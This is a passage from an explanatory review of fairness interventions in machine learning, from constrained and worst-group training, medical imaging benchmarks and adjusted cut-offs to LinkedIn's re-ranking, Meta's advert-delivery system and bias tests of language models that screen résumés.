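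Suppose an ordinary mistake has a loss of 1, and the penalties currently add 0.2 to the loss for approving anyone in group A and subtract 0.2 from the loss for approving anyone in group B.

| Borrower | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | Weight in next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A, defaulted | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B, repaid | 1 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| B, defaulted | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

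The weight is the difference between the penalty for approving a borrower and the penalty for refusing one. The next round of training will put more weight on refusing defaulters in A and approving good borrowers in B. If the added penalty rose above 1, refusing a good borrower in A would carry a smaller penalty than approving one, and the procedure would train the model to make that mistake.

Reweighing, described in the previous section, calculates its weights once from the data, while constrained training keeps adjusting them in response to the model's decisions. This probably explains why reweighing often left substantial disparities in Agarwal and colleagues' tests and their own method did not. They used four datasets of about 8,000 to 60,000 people each, covering income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Almost every method they tried, including separate cut-offs for each group,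 greatly reduced the gaps with little loss of accuracy. The largest relative increase in error came when the models predicted who had a prestigious job in the Dutch census. The paper shows these results in charts, without exact figures.

The method has practical drawbacks. It produces several models and picks one at random for each decision, which Gillis and colleagues consider unusable in lending. A developer can instead train one model for each of many fixed penalties and keep the best, but with more than a few groups there are too many combinations of penalties to try. Like reweighing, the method needs the protected attribute during training. Its limit also applies equally to all decisions, which is why similar constraints failed in the tax simulations, where only the highest scores mattered.

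### Levelling down and the worst-served group

A model can satisfy a limit on the gap by levelling down. The table compares a baseline with four invented alternatives.

| Model | Error in A | Error in B | Gap | Error in worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 20% |
| Levels down | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 20% |
| Harms both groups | 23% | 23% | 0 points | 23% |
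| Helps B, harms A | 14% | 16% | 2 points | 16% |
| Helps B only | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 15% |

The model that levels down doubles A's error and leaves B's unchanged. A developer who looked only at the gap would still prefer it to the model that lowers B's error without raising A's.

Worst-group training avoids this by minimising the loss of whichever group the model serves worst:

minimise, over all models h, the largest of the groups' average losses

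By this standard, the last model in the table is the best. A common version, GroupDRO, gives extra weight during training to the group with the highest current loss. Making group A worse never improves the score, but the objective still allows it, because a model with 15% errors in both groups would score as well as the last one in the table.

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) argue that the right objective depends on the decision. Equal performance across groups matters when patients compete for a fixed number of intensive-care beds. In diagnosis, a correct result for one patient does not disadvantage another, so they consider it more appropriate to help the worst-served group as much as possible.

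### Medical scans

The MEDFAIR benchmark compares ordinary training with ten alternatives, including GroupDRO, oversampling of small groups, and several methods that hide the patient's group from the network. Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models on ten datasets, ranging from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. No alternative did significantly better than ordinary training on overall AUC, the AUC of the worst-served group, or the gap between groups. The result held when they tested the models on scans from another hospital or type of scanner.

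The test compares the methods by their rank on each dataset, not by how much they differ, so it could miss a method that helps a lot in a few settings. It does show that none of them helps reliably. One reason may be that each method addresses a particular problem, such as too few records from one group, while real datasets have several problems at once. SWAD, which ranked highest for the worst-served group, was not designed for fairness. It averages the network's weights over many points in training, which tends to improve results for everyone but can widen the gap between groups.

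Changing the rule for choosing among ordinarily trained models helped more. Developers usually keep the model with the best overall AUC. Zong and colleagues instead set aside any model that another could beat for one group without doing worse for the rest, then picked the one with the highest AUC for its worst-served group. This significantly improved that group's AUC without significantly reducing overall AUC.

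Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, after testing about a dozen methods on seven image datasets, two of them of skin lesions. They count a method as harmless only if every group's error is no higher than under ordinary training. Many of the specialised methods did not reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary model. Data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images, consistently narrowed the gaps between groups without reducing accuracy. The choice of optimiser (the rule for updating the network during training) and its learning rate (the size of each update) affected fairness more than the network's depth did.

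However, Tan, Hu and Zhang's baseline is unusually hard to beat because they had already selected it for fairness, based on its accuracy in both groups. A hospital that had chosen its model by average accuracy might gain more from a specialised method, although it could first try choosing among its ordinary models by their accuracy in each group.

Developers can also apply a constraint to the network that reconstructs the image before diagnosis. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) reports that an equalised-odds constraint on this network reduced sex bias by a median of 16.5%, which it describes as modest.

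### Fairness in a new hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues had more success within a single hospital in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). The preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), describes training 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and five alternatives. The rate at which an ordinary network missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80. Some networks trained with GroupDRO, or with adversarial training that hides the patient's group, closed this gap at a similar AUC.

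The two findings are compatible. Yang and colleagues looked for the best result among many settings for each disease, while MEDFAIR tested whether any method was better across ten datasets. Yang and colleagues also measured gaps in missed diagnoses at a particular cut-off, whereas MEDFAIR used AUC, which does not depend on a cut-off. A hospital that tunes carefully may therefore find a fair model for one disease even if no method is dependable in general.

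The fairer networks did worse on other measures. When predicting whether an X-ray was normal, networks with smaller gaps in errors between groups had larger gaps in calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies. The fairer networks' average precision and F1 scores also fell.

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston networks on X-rays from other places, including California, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but networks that were fairer in Boston were not consistently fairer elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and protected attribute, they tended to be less fair elsewhere. In 3 more, the relationship between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak.

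A gap can reappear because a new hospital affects groups differently:

new gap = old gap + change in group 1's error − change in group 2's error

For example, a network trained on Californian X-rays had almost no gap between men and women when classifying X-rays as normal or not. In Boston, the share of ill patients it wrongly classified as healthy rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points that nothing in the Californian data would have revealed.

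If a developer has no data from the new hospital, the gap between groups in the original data may not be the best guide for choosing a network. Across 42 tests, Yang and colleagues got smaller gaps elsewhere by choosing networks whose internal features revealed least about the patient's group. Adversarial training, which removes this information, also did best on average. The direction of these results is plausible, but the paper probably overstates their certainty. Comparing 42 results cannot produce p-values as small as the ones reported (below 10⁻⁹⁰), so Yang and colleagues probably ran the test on thousands of resampled averages.

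*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a September 2026 review, adds that even success on another hospital's old records does not show how a model will perform in use, because patients and clinical practice change.

### When one group's gain is another's loss

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, asked who gains and who loses when a fairness method narrows a gap between groups. They applied eight methods to 44 prediction tasks built from five tabular datasets and four types of model, and ran each combination 20 times. The methods include adversarial debiasing, reweighing and adjustments to finished predictions, so the results cover more than changes to training objectives. The 32 tasks with a single protected attribute gave 256 comparisons with ordinary training.

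| | Rose significantly | No significant change | Fell significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advantaged group** | | | |
| Selection rate | 19 | 104 | 133 |
| True-positive rate | 19 | 107 | 130 |
| **Disadvantaged group** | | | |
| Selection rate | 164 | 84 | 8 |
| True-positive rate | 142 | 103 | 11 |

The disadvantaged group's true-positive rate rose in 55% of the 256 comparisons, and the advantaged group's fell in 51%. The study does not report how often both happened in the same comparison, but the totals imply that they did in at least 16 comparisons (6%) and at most 130 (51%).

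Chen, Li and colleagues call the pattern "zero-sum", but how much one group lost for each point the other gained depended on the method. Reweighing raised the disadvantaged group's average true-positive rate by 5.5 points and lowered the other group's by 5.8. FairSMOTE, which adds artificial records and removes labels it flags as biased, raised the disadvantaged group's rate by 8.1 points and lowered the other group's by 3.5.

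These results are better than those from image recognition, where earlier studies found that fairness methods often made every group worse off. This is probably because large image networks can fit their training examples almost perfectly. A network that makes no errors in training has no gap in training errors between groups, so it may satisfy a fairness constraint in training and still be unfair to new people. The tabular models still made errors on 9% of their training examples, and the methods affected new people in much the same way as people in the training data.

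As a remedy, the researchers tried applying MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group. MirrorFair trains one model on the original data and another on a counterfactual version, then combines their predictions. The advantaged group kept the ordinary model's predictions. Compared with using MirrorFair for everyone, this raised the advantaged group's true-positive rate in 16 of 32 tasks and lowered it in one. The disadvantaged group did about as well as before, and overall accuracy was unchanged in 28 tasks.

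But the gaps were wider, because the advantaged group no longer lost anything. The selection-rate gap was significantly larger than under MirrorFair in 16 tasks and smaller in one. The remedy also raised the overall share of favourable decisions by 3.3 points on average, compared with 2.3 for MirrorFair. A bank with money to lend might accept that, but a hospital programme with a fixed number of places could not. In US lending, the remedy would probably also count as disparate treatment.

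### Searching for a fairer face-recognition network

The methods so far change how a model learns but usually keep its design. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) instead searched for a fairer design for face recognition. Their networks turn each photograph into a list of numbers, and photographs of the same person should have similar lists. A network makes an error when the closest match to a photograph shows someone else. A photograph's rank is the number of photographs of other people that are closer to it than the right match, and rank disparity is the difference between men's and women's average ranks.

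They first trained 29 existing network designs, in 355 runs with various settings, on two collections of celebrity photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2. Disparities remained even though both training sets had equal numbers of men and women, so balancing the data was not enough. Among the networks with reasonably low error, error and disparity were only weakly related (correlations of 0.11 and 0.29), so the most accurate design was not necessarily the fairest.

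The researchers then took an accurate design, the Dual Path Network, and varied the three operations in its repeating block. Each operation could use one of three filter sizes and rescale its values before filtering, after filtering or not at all. That gives nine options for each operation and 9³ = 729 designs. The search also varied the loss function, the optimiser and the learning rate. It trained candidates briefly, trained the promising ones further, and used the results to select the next candidates, aiming for low error and low disparity.

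| Network | Error | Rank disparity |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on VGGFace2** | | |
| Found by the search | 3.66% | 0.23 |
| Dual Path Network | 3.56% | 0.27 |
| ReXNet | 4.09% | 0.27 |
| Swin | 5.47% | 0.38 |
| **Trained on CelebA** | | |
| Best found by the search | 3.22% | 1.96 |
| ArcFace | 11.30% | 4.60 |

On VGGFace2, the new network had a 15% smaller disparity than the Dual Path Network, at almost the same error. On CelebA, it had less than half the disparity of ArcFace, an established method, and a much lower error. But the baselines are uncertain, because elsewhere the same paper gives different errors for them, 4.35% for ArcFace on CelebA and 3.98% for the Dual Path Network on VGGFace2. The new network still has the smaller disparity, but its accuracy advantage on CelebA could be either about one percentage point or about eight.

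Dooley and colleagues also combined their networks with existing fairness methods. One method deliberately levels down by randomly corrupting the labels of the better-served group. It cut one network's disparity from 2.18 to 0.03 but raised its error from 3.25% to 5.20%. It increased both disparity and error in another network.

The improvements largely carried over to other data. On six other face datasets, the network trained on VGGFace2 was 3 to 8 points more accurate than the best standard network. The researchers had searched only for fairness between men and women, but no standard network beat the new ones on both accuracy and racial fairness. The largest gap between age groups was still 18.8 points for the VGGFace2 network, compared with 21.1 for the fairest standard one. These tests used public photo collections, not the images that police or border agencies work with.

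Part of this search is tuning, and nobody knows how much of the gain comes from the design, because the researchers did not tune a standard design with the same effort for comparison. They tried at most 13 combinations of settings for each existing design, with only a few learning rates, while the search could choose any learning rate within a range. In their own results, the same Dual Path Network, trained on VGGFace2, was 93% accurate on one of the other datasets with one optimiser and 79% with another. That 14-point difference is about four times the new network's lead over the better version.

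Das and Dooley (2023, *Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS*) applied the same approach to income and reoffending data. They varied the number and size of the layers in two types of network, along with the training settings. Searching for accuracy alone sometimes produced slightly more accurate models, but with much larger gaps. Searching for both goals produced models that matched or beat a dozen standard fairness methods, including constrained training. However, they ran the competing in-processing methods with default settings, so any advantage over those methods could again come from better tuning rather than a better design.

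## Adjusting scores and rankings after training: public services, LinkedIn and Meta

Post-processing adjusts a trained model's outputs, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. It works with any model that produces scores, so an organisation can add it to a system already in use. Researchers have tested it on records from public programmes, and LinkedIn and Meta have used versions of it in live products.

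### Separate cut-offs for a fixed number of places

In this invented example, an outreach programme has four places for ten candidates. A model ranks them by predicted need, and the programme later learns who needed help.

| Rank | Group | Needed help | Share of group's people in need found so far | One cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Yes | 25% | Selected | Selected |
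| 2 | A | Yes | 50% | Selected | Selected |
| 3 | B | Yes | 25% | Selected | Selected |
| 4 | A | Yes | 75% | Selected | – |
| 5 | A | No | 75% | – | – |
| 6 | B | Yes | 50% | – | Selected |
| 7 | A | Yes | 100% | – | – |
| 8 | B | No | 50% | – | – |
| 9 | B | Yes | 75% | – | – |
| 10 | B | Yes | 100% | – | – |

With one cut-off, the top four candidates get the places. The programme reaches three of A's four people in need but only one of B's four, so the true-positive-rate gap is 50 percentage points.

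To close the gap, the developer goes down each group's list separately and records next to each candidate the share of the group's people in need found up to that point. The developer then sorts all ten candidates by that share, lowest first, using the model's score to break ties, and takes the first four. This gives each group two places and reaches half of the people in need in each group.

Precision, the share of selected people who need help, is 100% either way. But places are limited, so B gains a place only because A loses one. The person ranked sixth replaces the person ranked fourth.

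The programme can't know in advance who will need help, so it has to do this calculation on earlier candidates whose outcomes it knows. It then keeps the number of places for each group, here two each, and fills them with the highest-scoring new candidates. Reusing the old cut-off scores would be risky because scores can drift over time, and the programme might then select too many or too few people.

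### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the idea in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They call equal true-positive rates "equality of opportunity". They also proposed a stricter standard, equalised odds, which requires equal false-positive rates as well.

Cut-offs alone often can't meet the stricter standard. Lowering a group's cut-off raises both of its rates, so each group has a curve of possible pairs, called an ROC curve. Suppose a lender sets cut-offs that approve 20% of defaulters in each group, and these approve 90% of good borrowers in A but only 70% in B. No cut-off for B can match A's results. The lender can match the groups only by making enough of A's decisions at random to bring its results down to B's, which is levelling down. Accepting a small difference between the groups, such as five percentage points, reduces the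 need for random decisions and sometimes removes it.

### Four public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) ran the fullest test on real policy problems in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. Three of their four cases came from work with government agencies. The fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a charity through which American teachers ask for donations for their classrooms. In each case, they trained models on past records, used data on a later group of people or properties to decide how many places each group should get, and measured the results on data from a still later period.

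| | Mental-health outreach | Housing inspections | School dropout | Classroom crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Johnson County, Kansas | San Jose, California | San Salvador, El Salvador | United States |
| Model predicts | Jail booking within a year | Safety violation within a year | Student not returning next year | Request not fully funded in four months |
| Base rate | 12% | 43% | 25% | 24% |
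| Places | 500 | 500 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Groups compared | White and non-white people | Higher- and lower-income areas | Over-age and other students | Poorer and less poor schools |
| Relative gap in true-positive rate, before | 50% | 50–250% | Up to 250% | 50–250% |
| Gap after | Near zero for Black and white people | Much smaller | Much smaller | Much smaller |
| Change in precision | At most 1 point | At most 1 point | At most 1 point | At most 1 point |

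The gaps are relative, so a gap of 50% could mean that the model finds 30% of the white people who will return to jail and 20% of the others who will. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant.

The most detailed evidence comes from mental-health outreach, where the county wanted to offer help to people with a history of mental illness before they were jailed again. Without adjustment, the chosen models' true-positive rate was 40–100% higher for white people than for Black people, depending on the year. With separate cut-offs for each group, the two rates were about equal. The adjustment lowered precision by an average of 0.06 percentage points across all the models the researchers tried. Results for Hispanic people also improved but varied more from year to year, probably because this group made up only about 11% of the population.

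The size of the improvement in the other programmes is less certain. Rodolfa and colleagues plot the gaps but mostly don't give the figures. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021), which covers the same programmes, reports original gaps of 30–100% instead of 50–250%. Like the first paper, it reports that separate cut-offs removed the gaps entirely in most cases, with a negligible loss of precision.

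### Why limited places keep the loss small

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the shortage of places is part of the explanation. When a programme can help only a few people, its cut-off is high, and many people just above and just below it need help. Suppose the county moves 40 of its 500 places from people just above the cut-off in one group, 50% of whom will return to jail, to people just below it in another, 48% of whom will. The list then includes about one fewer person who will return to jail, so precision across all 500 places falls by about 0.2 percentage points.

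People in need are rarer further down a ranking, so each extra place finds fewer of them. A programme with plenty of places would therefore lose more precision, because it would have to move more places to close the same gap and more of those would go to people who don't need help. But when Rodolfa and colleagues varied the number of places in the mental-health case, precision with and without the adjustment stayed almost identical throughout, so their explanation is plausible but unproven. They also expect a larger loss where the model predicts much less well for one group, because the programme would have to select many people from that group to find enough who need help.

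Setting the cut-offs for the exact number of places also matters. The tax simulations did not do this, and separate cut-offs changed little there.

Lamba and colleagues tried several other methods on the four programmes, and none worked consistently:

- Removing the protected attribute from the data made the mental-health model slightly less fair and had no effect on housing inspections.
- Resampling the training data narrowed the gaps for schools and crowdfunding in many versions, but no version produced a fair model for the other two programmes.
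- Constrained training barely narrowed three of the gaps and widened the fourth, because its limit applied at the model's ordinary cut-off and not at the much higher one the programmes needed.
- Picking the fairest of many ordinary models closed the crowdfunding gap but lost nearly half of the precision. In the mental-health case a gap of 27% remained even after a large loss.

Using the best model for each group with separate cut-offs worked, but it was no more accurate than using one model for everyone. It was also less reliable for small groups, where a model can look good by chance.

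### Undoing the fairness adjustments

Constrained training failed in these programmes partly because it does not suit a fixed number of places. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared it with separate cut-offs on tasks without that limit. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to cut-offs because researchers often started from different underlying models, and because they required cut-offs to close the gap completely while allowing other methods to leave some of it.

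Their remedy, "unprocessing", removes a fairness adjustment so that the underlying models can be compared. Suppose a constrained model is 80% accurate with a gap of 5 points, and an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a gap of 20. Neither is clearly better. To compare them, the researcher gives the constrained model whichever group cut-offs make it most accurate, ignoring fairness. If its accuracy rises only to 81%, its scores are less informative than the ordinary model's. The ordinary model should then be more accurate than the constrained one when separate group cut-offs reduce its gap to 5 points too.

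Cruz and Hardt tested this on five prediction tasks from US census surveys, covering income, employment, health insurance, commuting and moving house, and on a smaller medical survey. They trained 11,000 models, using four ordinary types alone and with each of five fairness methods, and tried 50 random settings for each combination. For each task, they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, without considering fairness. They then adjusted its cut-offs to allow various gaps in error rates and tested the adjusted versions on new people.

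In every case, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others at the same gap, within the margin of error. Calculating the cut-offs for the adjustment usually took a few seconds, while the constrained training method of Agarwal and colleagues took at least ten times as long as ordinary training.

A theorem from the 2016 paper helps to explain this result. If a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, adjusting its cut-offs gives nearly the best accuracy that any method can achieve under equalised odds. Modern methods probably come close to the best possible predictions on large tables of census data.

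The loss from moving a cut-off also starts small. If a score means the same chance of repayment in every group, the most profitable cut-off is the same for all of them:

best cut-off = loss from a default / (loss from a default + profit from a good loan)

If a default costs as much as three good loans earn, the most profitable cut-off is a 75% chance of repayment, at which the bank expects to break even. If a good loan earns one unit, the bank expects to lose 0.12 units on a borrower with a 72% chance of repaying and 0.6 units on one with a 60% chance. A bank can therefore lower the cut-off a little for one group at almost no cost, but each further step costs more.

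Other fairness methods may sometimes produce better scores, even if adjusting cut-offs is the better way to control the gap. On three of the five census tasks, the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing had originally come from a fairness method. The results cover only tables of data, not images or text, and only gaps in error rates. On the medical survey, which had about 49,000 people, the margins of error were wide. Mathematicians have constructed cases in which adjusting cut-offs is not the best method, although Cruz and Hardt found none in their data.

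### Re-ranking candidates on LinkedIn

Recruiters pay LinkedIn to search its members for job candidates. A model scores everyone who matches the search by how likely they are to lead to a successful hire, and the site lists them from highest score to lowest. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the company changed the order to represent men and women in proportion.

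The system first works out each gender's share of all the candidates who match the search. It then fills the list from the top. At position k, a gender whose share is p should have at least k × p candidates so far, rounded down, and at most k × p, rounded up. The algorithm, DetGreedy, applies two rules:

1. If a gender is below its minimum, take its highest-scoring remaining candidate.
2. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender that is below its maximum.

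Suppose 60% of the matching candidates are men and 40% are women, and the four highest scores belong to men. Ranking by score alone would put no woman above fifth place. The algorithm also gives the first two places to men, but at the third place the minimum number of women is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which rounds down to one, so the best-scoring woman takes it. The fourth place goes to a man. At the fifth, the minimum rises to two, so another woman takes it.

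LinkedIn tested the algorithm for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw the new order.

| | Original ranking | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew for the less represented gender, top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent by recruiters | – | No significant change |
| Messages that candidates accepted | – | No significant change |

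Skew is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a gender's share of the top results to its share of all matching candidates. A skew of −0.259 means the less represented gender had about 77% of its proportional share, and −0.011 means about 99%. The changes in messages were within 1%. After the test, LinkedIn introduced the algorithm for all its recruiters worldwide.

This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because real recruiters could have ignored the new results or sent fewer messages. The test shows that women and men appeared in proportion and that recruiters used the product as much as before. But Geyik and colleagues report only the total number of messages, not how many went to women, and they didn't measure hiring, so the test doesn't show that more women got jobs. The algorithm also defines qualified candidates by the recruiter's search terms. If those terms exclude women unnecessarily,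 the list will too.

LinkedIn chose post-processing because the company changes its models and features often, and a separate re-ranking step works with any of them. Other rules also alter the list after scoring, for example by removing people who already work at the recruiter's company, so a correction at the end is more reliable than an earlier one.

DetGreedy can guarantee the minimums only when there are at most three groups. With four or more, such as combinations of gender and age, several groups can need the same position to meet their minimums. Geyik and colleagues offer another algorithm that avoids this by planning several positions ahead, but its ranking quality was somewhat lower in simulations.

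### How Meta adjusts bids for housing adverts

Meta, which owns Facebook, decides which users see an advert partly by predicting who will respond to it, so a landlord's advert may go mostly to one group even if the landlord asks to reach everyone in a city. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its system for housing adverts violated the Fair Housing Act by discriminating by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta settled within days. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* case page, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, stopped using one of its audience-selection tools for housing adverts, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

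The system started in January 2023. As Meta's vice president of civil rights explains (Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*), it compares the people who have seen an advert with the people whom the advertiser was willing to reach. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode. For each group, it calculates two shares:

- The **delivery ratio** is the group's share of the advert's impressions, where each showing counts as one impression.
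- The **eligible ratio** is the group's share of all the impressions that the advert's eligible audience received over the past 30 days, from any advertiser.

The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the impressions. If women and men each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but women receive 65% of the impressions and men receive 35%, the variance is ½ × (15 + 15) = 15%. Meta would have to move 15% of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience.

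The correction takes place in the auction that decides which advert a user sees. The advert with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score

Meta normally sets the bid for the advertiser, within the advertiser's budget. The new system multiplies that bid by another number. In an invented example, a housing advert with a bid of 2, a 3% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.01 has a total value of 0.07 and loses to a rival advert at 0.08. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.5, the total value rises to 0.10 and the housing advert wins. The system can also lower the bid for users in a group that has already seen the advert too often.

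In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on how many housing adverts must stay within a variance limit in each four-month period.

| Limit on variance | Adverts with at least 300 impressions | Adverts with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

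The consultancy Guidehouse, an outside reviewer, published five reports up to October 2024. The first found that Meta had exceeded every target. However, Guidehouse calculated the results from totals that Meta supplied, so it mainly checked Meta's arithmetic.

### An outside test of Meta's system

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system without Meta's help. They bought 36 pairs of identical adverts for products such as hair care, golf, insurance and university courses, with a budget of $20 for each advert. In each pair, they declared one advert as a housing advert to switch the system on. They used half the pairs to measure race and half to measure sex.

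The system clearly changed who saw the adverts. It reduced the variance by race from above 10% in all 18 pairs to below 10% in all 18, and below 5% in 15. Differences by sex were mostly small even without it. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average audience of the adverts with the system on. Because this partly assumes that the system works, the test is better evidence that the system makes the audiences of different adverts more alike than that it brings them to the right proportions.

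The system narrowed the gap, but on average it also reduced the adverts' reach by 9.8% and raised the advertiser's cost of reaching each thousand people by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-care advert, fewer people in both groups saw it, which is levelling down. For a housing advert, that would mean fewer people of every race learning about a home.

The targets do nothing to prevent this, as Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) also points out. They have two other weaknesses, according to Imana and colleagues:

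- They count impressions instead of people. An advert that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has no variance if the eligible ratios are equal.
- They count all adverts equally, whatever their size. In a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. If housing adverts are similar, Meta could leave out the largest ones and still meet its 81% target for race. There is no evidence that it has done so.

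The loss of reach may also be avoidable. When Imana and colleagues split an advert's budget between groups, the advert reached more people in every group than it did under Meta's system, and it cost the advertiser less.

In October 2023 Meta extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit, without any legally binding targets. The system seems to have had less effect on these adverts. The audience for Imana and colleagues' hair-care advert was 43–44% Black when they declared it as a housing advert, but 55–60% Black when they declared it as a job or credit advert, close to the 60–65% without the system.

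The Justice Department said court oversight of the settlement would last until June 27, 2026. Unless the court extended it, Meta no longer has to show that it meets the targets, although the Fair Housing Act still applies to its adverts. In December 2023, Meta promised to post future reviews on its announcement page, but the page had no later update as of July 2026.

### Knowing who belongs to which group

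Separate cut-offs require an organisation to know each person's group when it makes the decision. A school ministry usually knows its students' ages, but most US lenders don't know an applicant's race and aren't allowed to use it. Constrained training needs this information only while the model learns, so it may be the closest substitute for an organisation that can't use the information when making decisions.

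Meta's system partly avoids the problem. The component that adjusts bids doesn't receive a user's sex or race, only the advert's latest variance and a numerical summary of the user. But the summary must contain some information related to group membership, or the component could not shift the audience.

Errors in estimating race can also make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose an advert reaches 10% of Black users and 20% of white users, and a fifth of the people in each estimated group belong to the other. If those errors are unrelated to who sees the advert, the measured rates will be 12% and 18%, and the gap will appear to be 6 points instead of 10. Meta also adds random noise to its measurements to protect privacy. Guidehouse used artificial data to test how sensitive the results were to such choices, but artificial data can't show how often Meta's estimates are wrong about real users.

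### Treating the symptom

A more basic objection is that post-processing leaves the cause of a gap in place. Separate cut-offs change how many people an organisation selects from each group, but not their order within the group. If a hospital applied them to a score that predicts cost, it could identify the same share of high-cost patients in each group, but a very ill Black patient with low medical bills would still rank below a healthier Black patient with high ones. The mental-health programme has a similar weakness because its model predicts jail bookings rather than illness.

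The objection is a good reason to fix a bad target or poor data first, but a weak reason not to adjust cut-offs as well. Collecting better data can take years, and the county has to decide whom to help now. Some of the gap may also remain after those repairs. When Lamba and colleagues added separate cut-offs to models that had already gone through other fairness methods, the results consistently became fairer. But the results were no more accurate than with cut-offs alone, so combining the methods had no advantage in these programmes. Geyik and colleagues describe re-ranking as a "fail-safe" that complements work on the data and the model.

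A fair list also doesn't guarantee that people get equal help. Caseworkers may follow the model's recommendations for some people and overrule them for others. Lamba and colleagues point out that after-school tutoring does little for a student who has to work in the afternoon, even if the model chose the recipients fairly.

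## Language models that screen job applicants: prompts, internal edits and further training

Some employers now screen résumés with general-purpose language models, which are large neural networks that write text in reply to a request. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a large collection of text (pre-training), then trains it further to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer. An employer that uses the model had no say in its training data, labels or objective, and usually can't change that data afterward.

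The employer can still reword the prompt (its request to the model), remove details from the résumés, or re-rank the candidates afterwards, as LinkedIn does. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, the employer can also edit the model's internal activity or train it further. But many well-known models are available only as an online service. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) points out that instructions in the prompt are one of the few remedies open to users of those models.

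### The paired-résumé test

Researchers usually test these models with pairs of résumés that are identical except for cues to race or gender, such as the name. Economists developed the method to study human employers. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) defines the bias that such a test measures as

bias = average of [h(T(X, m)) − h(T(X, f))]

where X is an application, T(X, m) and T(X, f) are its male and female versions, and h is the model's decision, for example 1 for an interview and 0 for a rejection.

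Pairs in which both versions get the same decision add nothing to the gap. For example, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 24,024 pairs. The model accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap was therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white candidates.

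### Anti-bias instructions in realistic prompts

Earlier studies had found that telling a model to ignore race and gender nearly eliminated such gaps. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this instruction still works when the prompt looks more like a real employer's. They took up to 120 real résumés of IT workers and used names and pronouns to present each candidate as a Black or white man or woman.

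They tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four with published weights (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 27B, where "12B" means 12 billion weights). Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fairness.

With a simple prompt, the average race gap was below 2 points for all seven models, although GPT-4o favoured women by almost 4 points. Karvonen and Marks then named Meta as the employer and added job locations and text about company culture from its careers page. With these additions, all seven models favoured Black candidates by an average of 2 to 12 points and women by up to 7. Deleting the passages about diversity made little difference, and the models favoured the same groups when the prompt used details from General Motors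 or Palantir instead.

None of the four instructions worked reliably. One explicitly forbids both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favouring them. It held Mistral's race gap to 4 points, compared with 13 to 15 under the other three. But Gemini's gap under the same instruction was 11 points, larger than under two of the others. Every prompt contained an instruction, so the study can't show how much worse the models would have done without one.

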